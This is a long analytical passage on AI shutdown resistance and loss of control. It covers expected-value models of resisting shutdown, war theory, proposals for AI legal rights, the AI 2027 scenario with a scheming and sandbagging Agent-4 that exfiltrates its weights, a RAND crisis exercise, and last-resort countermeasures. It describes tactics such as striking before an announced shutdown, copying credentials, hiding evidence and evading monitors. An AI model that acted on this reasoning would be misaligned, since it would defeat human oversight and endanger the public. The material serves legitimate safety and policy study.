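value of resisting = *p* × *S* + (1 − *p*) × *F*

Here *p* is the chance that resistance succeeds, and *S* and *F* are how much success and failure are worth to the agent. Nobody has measured these quantities for a real system, but as an illustration, if *p* is 0.05, *S* is 100 and *F* is 0, then resisting is worth 5. That is more than complying with a total shutdown, which is worth 0, but less than complying with an arrangement worth 10.

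The calculation assumes that failed resistance leaves the agent no worse off than shutdown would. A 95 per cent chance of failure does not deter an agent that expects to lose everything anyway. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) makes the same point about legal penalties, which add no deterrent if a system already expects people to shut it down for good. An agent that would get 10 by complying would lose that if it resisted and failed.

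The operator's method affects both sides of the comparison, as these invented figures show.

| Type of shutdown | Chance that resistance succeeds | Value of resisting | Value of complying | Better for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total, at short notice | 0.05 | 5 | 0 | Resist |
| Total, announced a week ahead | 0.15 | 15 | 0 | Resist |
| Total, without warning | 0 | 0 | 0 | No difference |
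| Partial, at short notice | 0.05 | 5 | 10 | Comply |
| Partial, announced a week ahead | 0.15 | 15 | 10 | Resist |

Announcing a shutdown raises the chance of successful resistance because it gives the agent time to copy credentials or hide evidence. In the table, the agent would accept a partial shutdown at short notice but resist one announced a week ahead.

A slow shutdown lets the agent finish some of its work, which makes complying more attractive, but also gives it longer to resist. If each stage of the shutdown removes another tool, the agent's best chance to resist is at the start.

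A sudden shutdown leaves the agent no time to respond. But if the agent knows that its operator shuts systems down without warning, it may act before the operator has even planned a shutdown.

### Whether AI systems have such goals

An AI system can have a reason to resist being switched off even without a survival instinct, because staying on is useful for almost any unfinished task. As Stuart Russell, one of the researchers behind the off-switch game, put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Some critics disagree, arguing that a system would have no reason to resist unless someone had programmed it to preserve itself.

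To have a reason to resist, the agent needs a goal that it could advance by running past the planned shutdown time. Resistance gains nothing if the agent's goal extends only to its next step or includes stopping on request. Unfinished tasks and unclear instructions explain much of the resistance in laboratory tests, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were mostly trying to get a passing score. Short-term goals like finishing a task or passing a test could give an agent a reason to resist an imminent shutdown, but they are weak evidence that it would spend months preparing for one.

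Developers may also be able to train systems to accept correction. In the calculation, this would lower the value the agent places on resisting. If that value falls by 20, the same attempt is worth −15 instead of 5. Recent models rarely disobeyed stop requests they could verify, so training may already achieve this for ordinary tasks. Carey's argument still applies to the harder cases, because the mistake that gives a system the wrong goal could also affect its willingness to stop.

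A system also needs some chance of success to have a reason to act first. Salib and Goldstein limit their argument to systems that have goals that conflict with people's, can anticipate people's decisions, and are powerful enough that they might win a conflict with people but aren't certain to. They considered the systems of early 2026 too weak for a real contest because their owners could switch them off. OpenAI could still switch off the agents behind the July attack, but it had to find them first.

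### Fear on both sides

An operator who suspects that an agent will resist shutdown may shut it down at the first sign of odd behavior. An agent that expects this has a reason to act before it shows any such sign, which gives the operator a reason to act even sooner. The economist Thomas Schelling studied this problem during the Cold War. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), he asked whether a small initial chance of attack between two rational opponents could grow into a large one because each feared that the other would strike first out of fear.

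In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) notes that the political scientist Robert Powell denied that rational opponents would fall into such a spiral. Fearon thinks that if each side would attack only because it expected the other to, they should be able to solve the problem by talking. That may be harder for an operator and an AI system, because neither has much reason to believe the other's assurances.

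False alarms add to a system's reason to act first. Schelling points out in *The strategy of conflict* (1960) that a warning system can mistake an attacking plane for a seagull or a seagull for an attacking plane. For a given budget, making one error less likely usually makes the other more likely. The same trade-off applies to an AI monitor that triggers a shutdown. A more sensitive monitor catches more real threats, but an agent that knows about it has more reason to expect a mistaken shutdown.

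Fearon mainly asks why rational states go to war at all. War is costly, so there should be some settlement both sides would prefer. He finds two main explanations.

**Each side has private information and a reason to misrepresent it.** Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–5, Japan knew much better than Russia how well the Japanese army could fight. Claiming to be strong would not have convinced the Russians, and revealing its plans would have made them less likely to work. Similarly, an AI system may hide what it can do. An operator who describes the company's monitoring in detail to discourage resistance also helps the system evade that monitoring.

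**Neither side can trust the other to keep an agreement.** Fearon imagines two gunslingers who both prefer peace to a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff to enforce it, neither can believe the other's promise not to shoot. Peace can hold only if the advantage of striking first is no greater than the two sides' combined harm from fighting. For example, suppose each side wins 60 per cent of the time if it attacks first and 40 per cent if the other side does, and fighting does each side harm equal to 15 per cent of what is at stake. The advantage is 20 points and the combined harm is 30, so peace is possible. If the chances were 80 and 30 per cent, the advantage would be 50 points and no agreement would be stable.

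Fearon doubts that the advantage of striking first often causes wars by itself, and thinks it more often makes other disputes harder to settle. Even in July 1914, when European leaders thought the advantage was very large, they did not reason that some country would always want to attack.

Expected changes in power can also undermine promises. Germany was willing to risk war in 1914 partly because Russia was growing stronger. According to Fearon, a declining state fears the peace terms it will have to accept later, even if it does not expect an attack. Similarly, people might shut down an AI system because they doubt they could control its more capable successors. An AI system that expected stricter controls next month might decide that its best chance to resist is now.

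In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein (2025) argues that both of Fearon's explanations are especially likely to apply to AI with broadly human abilities. People find it hard to measure what AI systems can do or understand how they work, and the systems' abilities could increase suddenly. People and AI systems might also lack shared expectations about where a conflict should stop.

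The comparison with war has limits. A state doesn't own its enemy's territory, whereas an operator usually owns the computers its agent runs on and can read at least some of the agent's messages. The comparison becomes more useful if a system has copied itself to computers the operator doesn't control, or if people depend on it so much that shutting it down would cause serious harm.

### Legal rights as a safety measure

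Salib and Goldstein argue that the law could make peace the better choice for both sides. An AI system is now its developer's property. If a system's goals overlap with the developer's by 40 per cent, and a replacement's would overlap by 80 per cent, the developer has a strong reason to replace it. The courts and police would support the developer. But the developer has too little reason to be careful, because many other people could also be harmed if the system fought back.

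In their model, people and AI systems each choose whether to attack the other side or leave it alone. Shutting down or retraining an AI system counts as an attack. The table gives the human payoff first.

| | AI attacks | AI leaves people alone |
|---|---|---|
| **People attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **People leave AI alone** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Both therefore attack and receive 1,000, although each would receive 3,000 if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Salib and Goldstein chose the numbers themselves and acknowledge that other reasonable models could give different results.

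Salib and Goldstein think that giving AI systems a right not to be shut down would be a fragile remedy. Suppose people keep control of an AI system but the law makes them treat it better, so that people get 3,500 and the AI gets 1,500. The AI obeys because fighting would give it only 1,000, and people prefer 3,500 to the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone. But if a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no such arrangement would work, because people would have to give up at least 1,000 to make the AI obey, which would leave them with less than 3,000.

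The AI might also doubt that the right would last. People would give something up for everything the AI gained from such a right, so they would always be tempted to revoke it. Current models have another reason for doubt, because researchers often test them with invented companies and promises.

Salib and Goldstein therefore propose giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for harm, much like the rights companies have. An AI system could, for example, supply a cancer cure in exchange for computing power to use for its own goals. Courts could enforce small deals between humans and AI systems. They could not enforce a promise not to destroy each other, because the side that was destroyed could not sue. But each side would still have a reason not to destroy the other, because it would lose all their future deals.

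Suppose future trade added 4,000 to each side's payoff from peace. Peace would then be worth 7,000, more than the 5,000 from attacking a peaceful opponent, so on these figures trade removes the incentive to attack an opponent expected to stay peaceful. But a side that expected an attack would still do better by attacking, because it would get 1,000 instead of 0.

Trade also protects people only while they have something to offer. Salib and Goldstein reply that people could be useful trading partners even if AI systems were better at every task. Similarly, a surgeon may employ a secretary who types more slowly than she does, because her own time is worth more in the operating theatre. Salib and Goldstein accept that trade would not restrain an AI system that could reliably defeat people and needed nothing from them.

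Concessions may also reward threats. If an agent threatens to leak files and its operator cancels the shutdown, later agents may learn that threats work. Fearon notes that governments sometimes fight costly wars to avoid a reputation for giving in. A concession can also strengthen the side that receives it. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands, partly because it expected Stalin to use them to press for more. Giving an AI system computing power could strengthen it in the same way. A general law that granted AI systems rights in advance would be less likely to reward threats than a deal struck during a crisis, but it would still give them resources.

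### What each view recommends to operators

The off-switch game supports building systems that remain uncertain about what people want. It also supports avoiding mistaken shutdowns, because such a system has less reason to defer to an operator who often shuts agents down over false alarms. Carey's argument supports a small shutdown mechanism that engineers can check separately and that works even if the rest of the system has the wrong goal.

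Someone who doubts that AI systems have lasting goals would spend less effort on bargaining with them. The sensible policy would be to write clear instructions, train models to accept correction and keep an enforced stop available. These measures are probably enough for a company's payment agent.

An agent that expects to be shut down may gain by acting first, so operators have reason to prepare in private and cut off its credentials before telling it about the shutdown. They also have reason to give the agent something to gain by complying, for instance by promising to store its weights instead of deleting them. The promise would help only if the agent believed it and valued being run again.

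Goldstein recommends measuring AI capabilities better, limiting how fast they improve, designing systems to resemble people, and giving AI a role in democratic institutions. An individual operator could do the first three, but only a government could do the last or grant the legal rights that Salib and Goldstein propose.

Preparing for a shutdown in secret conflicts with building trust. If an operator hides one shutdown, later systems may treat its promises as unreliable. As a compromise, the operator can publish the general rules for shutdowns, including what happens to the weights, but keep the timing of each shutdown secret. The operator should also refuse to improve the terms in response to a threat.

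The risk of provoking a dangerous system does not by itself justify leaving it running, because its chance of resisting successfully may grow. Suppose that chance is 0.01 today but will be 0.05 next month, and success is still worth 100 to the system. Resistance is worth 1 today, so a promise worth 2 is enough to make complying the better choice. Next month resistance will be worth 5, and the same promise will no longer be enough.

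## AI 2027: a committee decides whether to stop

An operator that suspects its AI system is dangerous could lose its lead by stopping the system if a competitor is close behind. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a fictional scenario, is the best-known account of that choice. In it, a company's most advanced model seems to be working against the company, and a committee votes on whether to keep using it. The scenario has a separate ending for each result of the vote.

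### A forecast written as a story

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote AI 2027 with Eli Lifland, a forecaster, and Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, who have worked on AI safety and policy. Their co-author Scott Alexander, a blogger, rewrote the text to make it more engaging. The group tried to predict events as accurately as it could, drawing on trends in AI, comments from over 100 people, and about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out decisions in an invented crisis. It wrote the disastrous ending first because that seemed most plausible, then returned to the committee's decision and wrote a more hopeful ending.

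A scenario is not evidence that its events will happen. Lifland said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *50* (2026), that the group wanted the story to be as plausible as possible for its level of detail, but that vaguer claims are more likely to be true. If a story has ten steps, and each has an 80 per cent chance of following from the one before, the whole story has about an 11 per cent chance of happening. AI 2027 can still show how one decision limits the next, because it specifies who knew what at each point.

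When AI 2027 was published, its authors thought 2027 was the single most likely year for the arrival of AI with broadly human abilities, although their median estimates were later. In July 2025 they added a year and a half to their median estimate of when an AI would outperform the best human programmers.

### The evidence against Agent-4

In the scenario, a fictional American company named OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its own AI research. China steals the weights of one of OpenBrain's models in February 2027, and DeepCent, the leading Chinese company, stays close behind. In August, American officials and OpenBrain agree to have an emergency shutdown system for data centres where they detect anything suspicious, but the system plays no part in the decisions that autumn.

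By September, 300,000 copies of OpenBrain's newest model, Agent-4, are doing research at about 50 times human speed. OpenBrain's training often failed to distinguish honest answers from answers that only looked honest, and Agent-4 ended up with goals that differ from the company's. Individual copies don't mind being switched off, which happens constantly in their work, but the copies as a group try to preserve themselves and gain influence. OpenBrain expects Agent-4 to design the next model, Agent-5. Instead of trying to escape, which would be riskier, Agent-4 plans to make Agent-5 loyal to Agent-4.

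An older model, Agent-3, finds the first evidence against Agent-4 while testing it. Adding random noise to Agent-4 improves its results on some safety research tasks. Noise would normally make a model worse, so the improvement suggests that Agent-4 has been underperforming on purpose. Probes, which look for patterns in a model's internal activity, also show copies of Agent-4 thinking about deception and AI takeover when their work gives them no reason to. But the probes are prone to false alarms, and OpenBrain's researchers have shown that their methods could not reliably detect or remove this kind of scheming. That doesn't show that Agent-4 is scheming, but it means a clean test result would be little evidence that it isn't.

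The safety researchers set out their case in an internal memo and ask the company's leaders to shelve Agent-4. They want to go back to Agent-3 and use it to design a model that people can understand, even if it is less capable. The leaders could do this on their own authority and are interested, but the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is only two months behind. Agent-4 also runs much of OpenBrain's daily work and its cybersecurity, so shelving it would weaken the company's defence against Chinese hackers.

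In October a whistleblower gives the memo to the *New York Times*. The public, Congress and America's allies learn of Agent-4, and the White House sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders. Kokotajlo and colleagues think it "very plausible" that nobody would catch such scheming, so the people in their story may have more warning than real operators would.

### A rival two months behind

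The worried researchers ask the committee to end all internal use of Agent-4. Their opponents reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that slowing down would give up America's lead, unless the government sabotages the Chinese project, probably with military strikes, or negotiates a last-minute treaty. As a compromise, the chief executive suggests adding safety training and monitoring Agent-4 more closely while research continues at almost full speed.

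Competition makes stopping look like a large sacrifice because the committee can measure the lead it would lose but can only guess at the danger. Even a small danger can justify a pause, though. Suppose the members believe they would have a 50 per cent chance of losing the race if they paused, and an AI takeover would be ten times as bad as losing. Pausing is then worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a takeover by more than five percentage points.

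How much a pause reduces the chance of losing control depends partly on OpenBrain's Chinese rival, DeepCent. In both endings of "AI 2027", DeepCent's AI is also misaligned, so China's government would not control the result if China won the race. This weakens the argument for racing, but it also means the danger would have remained if only OpenBrain had stopped.

The newsletter Import AI (2026) described a paper that models such a race between firms. If the firms have little trust in each other, every equilibrium (an outcome in which no firm would gain by changing course alone) ends in disaster. With moderate trust, they might stop at once or race until disaster. With high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. Import AI concluded that any slowdown would need ways for companies to share information and check each other's claims.

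People inside AI companies have described the same pressure. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that several OpenAI researchers had signed a petition about pacing AI development. One of them, Alex Zhao, warned that fear of falling behind could drive governments to tolerate catastrophic risks. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that in July 2026 the group behind *AI 2027* called for the major powers to agree on a "verified slowdown" that would spread the development of superhuman AI over perhaps a decade. The committee in the scenario has no such agreement and has to decide within weeks.

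### The vote to continue

In the first ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. OpenBrain changes the model's written rules and retrains it slightly. The warning signs disappear, but Agent-4 is still misaligned and now hides it more carefully. These quick fixes leave the company worse off than if it had done nothing, because its leaders now believe they have dealt with the problem.

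People have several more chances to stop the AI, each at a higher price.

| Time in the scenario | Who could still stop the AI | What stopping would cost |
|---|---|---|
| November 2027, when OpenBrain starts using Agent-5 | The committee and the President | A three-month lead, although China is offering large concessions for a joint pause |
| December 2027 | The government and OpenBrain, which could probably still pull the plug | An adviser that senior officials use for hours a day, and a booming economy |
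| Mid-2028 | Officials on paper, but they accept almost all of Agent-5's advice and it has subverted the monitoring | An AI that runs much of the economy and the military build-up |
| 2029 onwards | Nobody | No longer a choice |

In 2029 the American and Chinese AI systems negotiate a treaty under which a jointly designed successor replaces them both. The successor inherits their goals, and in mid-2030 it kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. Kokotajlo and colleagues put people's last plausible chance of keeping control in December 2027, more than two years earlier.

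Nobody in this ending tries to shut the AI down, so a shutdown attempt doesn't cause the disaster, and the possibility of a shutdown delays it. Agent-5 could attempt a coup in late 2027, but people might still manage to switch it off, so it spends its time making itself useful and trusted instead. It has a reason to wait, unlike the system in the previous section's calculation, which had a reason to act at once because it expected to be shut down. Agent-5 can influence whether anyone orders a shutdown, and it makes sure the committee never sees evidence that would lead to one.

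### The vote to slow down

If two members change sides, the vote is 6–4 the other way. The committee leaves Agent-4 running at first, but OpenBrain locks the memory that its copies share. The copies then have to write to each other in English on Slack, where weaker models can read every message. Those models find lies that Agent-4 told earlier, and the safety team uses those lies to train a lie detector.

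OpenBrain also brings in several dozen outside experts. They isolate versions of Agent-4 saved one week earlier, two weeks earlier and so on, and ask each one the same questions about its research. Because the versions cannot coordinate their answers, they contradict each other. The experts discover that Agent-4 has largely worked out how to interpret the inner workings of AI models, and has hidden this so that it can make its successor loyal to itself. OpenBrain's leaders finally have enough evidence to shut it down.

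Locking the shared memory partially stops Agent-4, and it works partly because OpenBrain monitors the channel that replaces the memory and keeps investigating. AI 2027 may be optimistic here. Agent-4 finds no substitute for its shared memory, although it is far more capable than the new agents at OpenAI, which were exchanging messages again within two days of the company's July 2026 repair.

The shutdown slows OpenBrain down. Its next model, Safer-1, speeds up research 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4, and by December DeepCent has caught up. OpenBrain recovers because the President makes five smaller American companies sell it most of their computing power, help that a company without government support could not count on. The sales raise OpenBrain's share of the world's computing power from 20 to 50 per cent, and it is ahead again by February 2028.

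People keep control in this ending, although a small committee holds much of the power. AI 2027 presents slowing down as the better choice, but it does not endorse many of the later decisions, and it acknowledges that the ending makes optimistic technical assumptions. One easily missed assumption is that Agent-4, which is misaligned, won't sabotage its replacement, Safer-1, while helping OpenBrain train it.

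### Would Agent-4 have waited?

A reader objected online that Agent-4 gives up too easily in the slowdown ending. Agent-4 is better than any human at AI research and hacking, and it runs the company's security, but it doesn't resist when the committee locks its memory.

One author called this perhaps the best objection the group had received and offered several replies. Agent-4 might be brilliant at research but much weaker at office politics. If it were good enough at politics to sway the committee, the result would be the first ending. The committee might also make its decision where Agent-4 couldn't observe it, and it would be very risky for Agent-4 to try to escape while people were gathering evidence.

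The reader answered that doing nothing was risky too. Agent-4 could plant a hidden way back into the network, or let a competitor steal its weights and blame the competitor's skill. Locking the memory would also take planning and testing, which would be hard to hide from the system in charge of security. The author agreed that these strategies were plausible, but said no player had tried them in the group's exercises. That is weak reassurance, because the players were people imagining what a more capable system would do.

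AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) takes up the objection in a new scenario. Agent-4 expects that OpenBrain may discover its misalignment, so it plans ahead. When safety researchers circulate their memo at the end of September, Agent-4 carries out its plans by letting Chinese hackers steal its weights and covering their tracks. OpenBrain locks the shared memory in October, after the theft.

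The President then orders Agent-4 and a competitor's model to test each other. Agent-4 has already altered its own records, and the results are ambiguous, but the President decides that Agent-4 is probably misaligned and orders OpenBrain to shut down every running copy. OpenBrain cannot shut down the copies in China. DeepCent soon freezes those as well, but by then Agent-4 has sent its weights to cryptocurrency-mining sites and small cloud providers around the world. In November it has the weights posted publicly, so any government with enough computing power can run Agent-4.

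In this version, the prospect of a shutdown does lead to the loss of control, about a month before anyone orders one. Agent-4 learns of the prospect from the memo while it still controls the company's security. OpenBrain might have prevented the theft by taking Agent-4 off security work before circulating the memo. The story is not evidence that a real system would behave this way, because AI Futures Project decided at the outset that Agent-4 would not "go down without a fight".

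The new scenario also responds to critics who said that *AI 2027* left out the other large American AI companies. OpenBrain now has two domestic competitors only a month behind, so it could lose its lead by pausing even briefly. Other critics doubted that Agent-4 would build Agent-5, since it might be unable to guarantee its successor's loyalty. *AI 2027* had already listed this possibility among the reasons why a misaligned AI might try to escape. If Agent-4 could not trust its successor, being replaced would threaten its goals as much as being shut down would.

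### Control lost before anyone tries to stop

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares also tell a story of lost control in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their fictional AI, Sable, hides its aims from the company that built it and secretly runs a copy of itself on computers outside the company's control. The company could still switch off the copies it knows about, but it has no reason to, and doing so would not stop the hidden one. As in the first ending of *AI 2027*, the disaster is not set off by an attempted shutdown.

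In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano imagines a world that has handed much of its business, policing and government to AI. Some of these systems seek influence, and they behave well because being useful is the best way to get it. They have less reason to keep behaving well once society could no longer recover from many of them failing at once. This kind of loss of control doesn't require an AI to escape or any single system to be powerful.

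Christiano expects the failure to come during a crisis such as a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few automated systems malfunction under the strain, which makes conditions more unusual for the others, and they begin to fail too. Frightened people make mistakes that add to the damage. People cannot recover from the collapse because they had come to depend on the systems before the crisis.

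Christiano's account describes attempts to stop AI systems at two points. Early on, an automated law-enforcement system might start seizing resources and defending itself when people try to decommission it, but society can still recover. Later, military leaders might give an order and find that their automated forces ignore it. They could panic and try something stronger, but that would depend on the same kind of systems and could fail in the same way.

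Stopping small failures could make later ones harder to prevent. Christiano thinks society may not act until it has had a clear warning, and if operators are good at stopping minor faults early, it may never get a medium-sized warning. He considers reducing people's dependence on fragile automation before a crisis, but this might itself be very expensive. A government would also have to do it while its rivals went on automating, and he expects that countries that sharply slowed their automation would quickly fall behind economically and militarily.

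## A simulated government response and the plans for a real one

The committee in *AI 2027* knew which AI system it might have to stop, but in a 2025 exercise run by the American research organisation RAND, officials first had to work out whether an AI system was attacking them at all. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of this exercise, called "Robot Insurgency", each with different participants.

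### The Robot Insurgency exercise

Each two-hour run required no preparation. The participants played the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, a group of senior officials who advise the US President in a crisis, and a facilitator played the National Security Advisor. Players represented the interests of their assigned posts but did not have to imitate the people who held them. RAND set the story 12 to 18 months ahead, with technology and politics much the same as in 2025.

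In the first turn, the committee learned of a huge cyberattack on software-controlled machines, including driverless vehicles, drones, robots and equipment in water and power systems. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the United States. Intelligence reports described similar attacks worldwide, and nobody knew who was responsible.

The second turn was set a week later. The committee received confirmation that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents had spread through computer systems around the world and begun taking over factories. They did not communicate, and nobody knew what they wanted.

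Current and former government officials filled 17 of the 50 places across the four runs, 11 of them in a single run. Analysts from RAND and other research organisations filled the rest.

### Why the culprit mattered so much

Participants focused mainly on attribution in the first turn, trying to work out who had carried out the attack, because their preferred response depended on it. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted a forceful response that would also forestall Chinese action elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad international coalition that included China. If a rogue AI agent was responsible, they needed China's help at once to lock down networks and stop the agent from spreading.

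The United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation. Suppose the committee blames China and sends warships towards Taiwan, then learns a week later that AI agents launched the attack. The agents have had that extra week to spread, and the Chinese government, whose help the committee now needs, is preparing for war. The agents could benefit from this mistake without having planned it.

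Participants also looked for "no-regret" measures, which would make sense whoever was responsible for the attack. They suggested strengthening the cyber defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. Hugging Face took such a measure in July 2026 when it locked out intruders without knowing that they were OpenAI's agents. These measures can still do harm, since isolating a data centre would, for example, cut a hospital off from any records it keeps there.

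In all four runs, participants worried about further attacks. They said this uncertainty would push them towards more aggressive responses and preventive measures that were themselves disruptive. A government may therefore do more if it doesn't know whether the attack is over.

### No list of what to switch off

In every run, participants wanted to shut down machines that the attackers might have infected but questioned whether the government could do it. They did not know which machines were most at risk or which infrastructure to unplug first. They started with the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical sectors, but it names whole parts of the economy, such as energy, and they wanted much more detail.

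The government would also need help from the companies that make and operate the machines, some of them abroad. Some participants thought shutdown switches would have to be physical parts of the machines, in case an attacker had taken over the software. Two groups discussed what such switches would mean for security and civil rights. A system that let the government turn off every delivery robot in the country would tempt attackers who wanted to turn them off themselves.

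In the second turn, participants wanted to counterattack but were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. One group pointed out that the agents had probably compromised much of the world's telecommunications, so officials might be unable to coordinate any response by normal means. That group wanted secure communications set up in advance, and all the groups wanted backup systems for essential services.

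Two groups also disagreed about what to ask of the public. Some participants thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves, as a form of civil defence. Others replied that vigilantes could wreck systems the country needed to end the crisis.

RAND had written both turns in advance, so the fictional agents did not react to the committee's decisions. The exercise therefore cannot show whether a shutdown would have slowed the agents or made the attack worse. The second turn also told participants who was responsible, which a real government might take much longer to learn. The exercise also does not show how likely such an attack is, because RAND built the story around loss of control.

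The exercise is better evidence about preparation. Smith and colleagues report that many participants thought current capabilities would be insufficient and wanted a detailed response plan before a crisis began. RAND's analysts chose the main issues from their notes, but several gaps came up in every run. RAND planned to repeat the scenario with new features, such as a way to attribute the attack quickly or response plans for participants to criticise. Comparing those runs with the first four could help show whether faster attribution changes what people decide.

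### Three last resorts

Michael Vermeer, who co-wrote the report on the exercise, separately examined whether drastic measures would work against a rogue AI. His RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025) assumes that such a system has spread around the world, or soon will, and threatens people on a catastrophic scale. He considered three measures that the United States might be able to take quickly and on its own, and left out more local ones, such as cutting the power to a data centre.

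The United States would detonate nuclear warheads high above the ground, and each explosion would release an electromagnetic pulse. This burst of energy creates sudden high voltages in wires and can destroy the electronics attached to them. At the standard peak strength of 50,000 volts per metre, even a one-centimetre antenna would pick up 500 volts. But a windowless building with metal siding would weaken the field about tenfold, and large data centres may be especially well shielded.

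Each warhead would produce a strong electromagnetic pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering a tenth of the world's land, or 15 million square kilometres, would take about 150 warheads, with pauses between detonations for the atmosphere to recover. The pulse might damage power grids but leave many computers intact. If the AI system had backups or shielded robots, it might recover while people lacked the electricity, telephones and computers they needed to fight it. The launches would look exactly like a first strike to other nuclear powers, which might retaliate. Vermeer doubts that the pulse is a viable option.

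An internet shutdown would be difficult because the internet consists of roughly 200,000 separately managed networks and has few, if any, central points of failure. The largest network companies could make most of it unreachable by withdrawing the routes they announce to other networks. But they would all have to act at about the same time, most of them are probably outside the United States, and automatic systems might undo the change.

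It might be easier to shut down the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses. Nine of the 12 organisations that run its central servers have their headquarters in the United States. Most lookups would probably fail after a day, as stored copies of the addresses expired. But a capable AI system could use the numerical addresses directly, so the shutdown might disrupt people more than the AI system.

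Governments could also disconnect the internet physically. Networks connect to each other at more than 1,000 exchange points, and there are over 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the largest 10 to 20 exchange points and the main groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but satellites and private connections would remain. Any of these methods would at best contain the AI system. People would still have to find and remove its copies, and organise the search without the internet.

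One proposal for fighting a rogue AI system is "digital vermin", programs that would copy themselves onto as many computers as possible and use up the processing power the system needs. The rogue system might find and trigger a built-in off switch, but without one, people might be unable to get rid of the vermin afterwards.

Another proposal is a "hunter/killer AI" that would find and delete copies of the rogue system. It might need so much independence to succeed that people could lose control of it too. But its operators could give it whole data centres, while the rogue system might have to steal computing power from scattered devices. Vermeer thinks AI tools are more likely to work than the other two measures, though such tools are highly speculative.

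The pulse and the internet shutdown are much more certain to harm people than to harm the AI system. Vermeer suggests that governments might combine the measures, beginning with the hunting software, then restricting the internet, and keeping the pulse as a last resort. The software would have to come first because it would need the internet to spread. His more practical recommendation is to coordinate with other countries and companies before a crisis. They could then carry out many local shutdowns quickly, which would do less damage than a single global one.

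### Circuit breakers and the escalation ladder

In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) proposes a plan for choosing among such measures. He covers only catastrophic incidents, in which, by the 2026 International AI Safety Report's definition, regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. If it is impossible, no response plan can help, so people have to prevent such incidents. If it is extremely costly, he thinks the right response depends on whether an AI system is deliberately working against people.

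In an accidental loss of control, no system is trying to defeat its operators. For example, large numbers of AI agents might compete for electricity or money so fast that nobody can intervene. Breaking the connections between the agents ends the danger, so Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers that people can reset quickly, like the one that paused trading during the 2010 flash crash.

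In an adversarial loss of control, an AI system intends to undermine human control and can adapt to what people do. For such cases, Gruetzemacher recommends an escalation ladder, in which officials choose each step deliberately. He takes the idea from nuclear strategists, who designed their ladders partly to signal to an enemy, but his is mainly meant to keep the response proportionate and make clear who can authorise it.

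He divides the measures into three classes by severity.

| Class | Accidental: circuit breakers | Adversarial: escalation ladder |
|---|---|---|
| 0: no serious restriction of critical infrastructure | Automatic kill switches, isolated environments, points where a person must approve the next step | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems, using other AI systems against the rogue one |
| 1: serious restrictions on critical infrastructure | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, dividing up national networks, emergency limits on computing | Dividing or shutting down networks, denying access to computing, a coordinated international response |
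| 2: widespread emergency shutdown | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries, disconnecting infrastructure across borders | Shutting down power and production despite catastrophic harm to people |

Class 0 measures disrupt at most a single data centre. In Gruetzemacher's example, an agent spreads malicious software from a data centre until its operators detect and stop it. They then either abandon further tests of the model or move them somewhere more secure. Two months after he published the paper, OpenAI faced a broadly similar problem, although its agents broke into another company's servers.

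Class 2 measures could interrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people. Gruetzemacher would require approval at the highest political level and very strong evidence that the threat is real, but he accepts that officials may not get such evidence quickly. He also warns that automatic triggers are generally a poor fit for these measures because a false alarm would be catastrophic, though he makes an exception for when an AI system has already damaged people's ability to order a shutdown.

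Gruetzemacher suggests moving up a class once the damage from the incident is roughly as large as the damage the stronger measures would cause. This would prevent drastic responses to small incidents, but it could be too slow if the damage is growing quickly. Suppose a shutdown would cause 50 units of damage, and the total damage from an incident is 1 unit on the first day and doubles every day. The incident's damage first exceeds 50 on the seventh day, when it reaches 64. Shutting down then brings the total damage to 114, compared with 51 on the first day. But if the incident's damage would have stopped by itself at 8, shutting down on the first day would have caused 50 units of damage to prevent 7. Officials therefore need to forecast future damage as well as measure the damage so far.

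### Keeping the system contained

Gruetzemacher distinguishes containing an AI system from removing the threat it poses. If officials restore power and networks while a copy survives, they may soon face the same danger. Each step on his ladder therefore stays in place until someone verifies that the threat is gone.

He imagines a rogue system that has hidden its weights across many people's home devices, along with a small program that monitors the news. When the program detects that governments are lifting their restrictions, it restarts the system, which can now learn from its failed attempt. This is speculative, but OpenAI had a simpler version of the problem in July 2026, when agents used secret key material that earlier agents had left behind.

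The rule can do great harm, because people may be unable to prove that no copy remains. If officials have shut down a power grid, every extra day of searching adds to the damage. Gruetzemacher suggests restoring only some services, for example turning the power back on but leaving networks disconnected. Computers could also restart in a restricted "safe mode" while staff check them. The surest method would be to replace the networks and computers entirely, but he doubts that anyone would do this unless the incident had nearly destroyed civilisation.

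### When the cause is unknown

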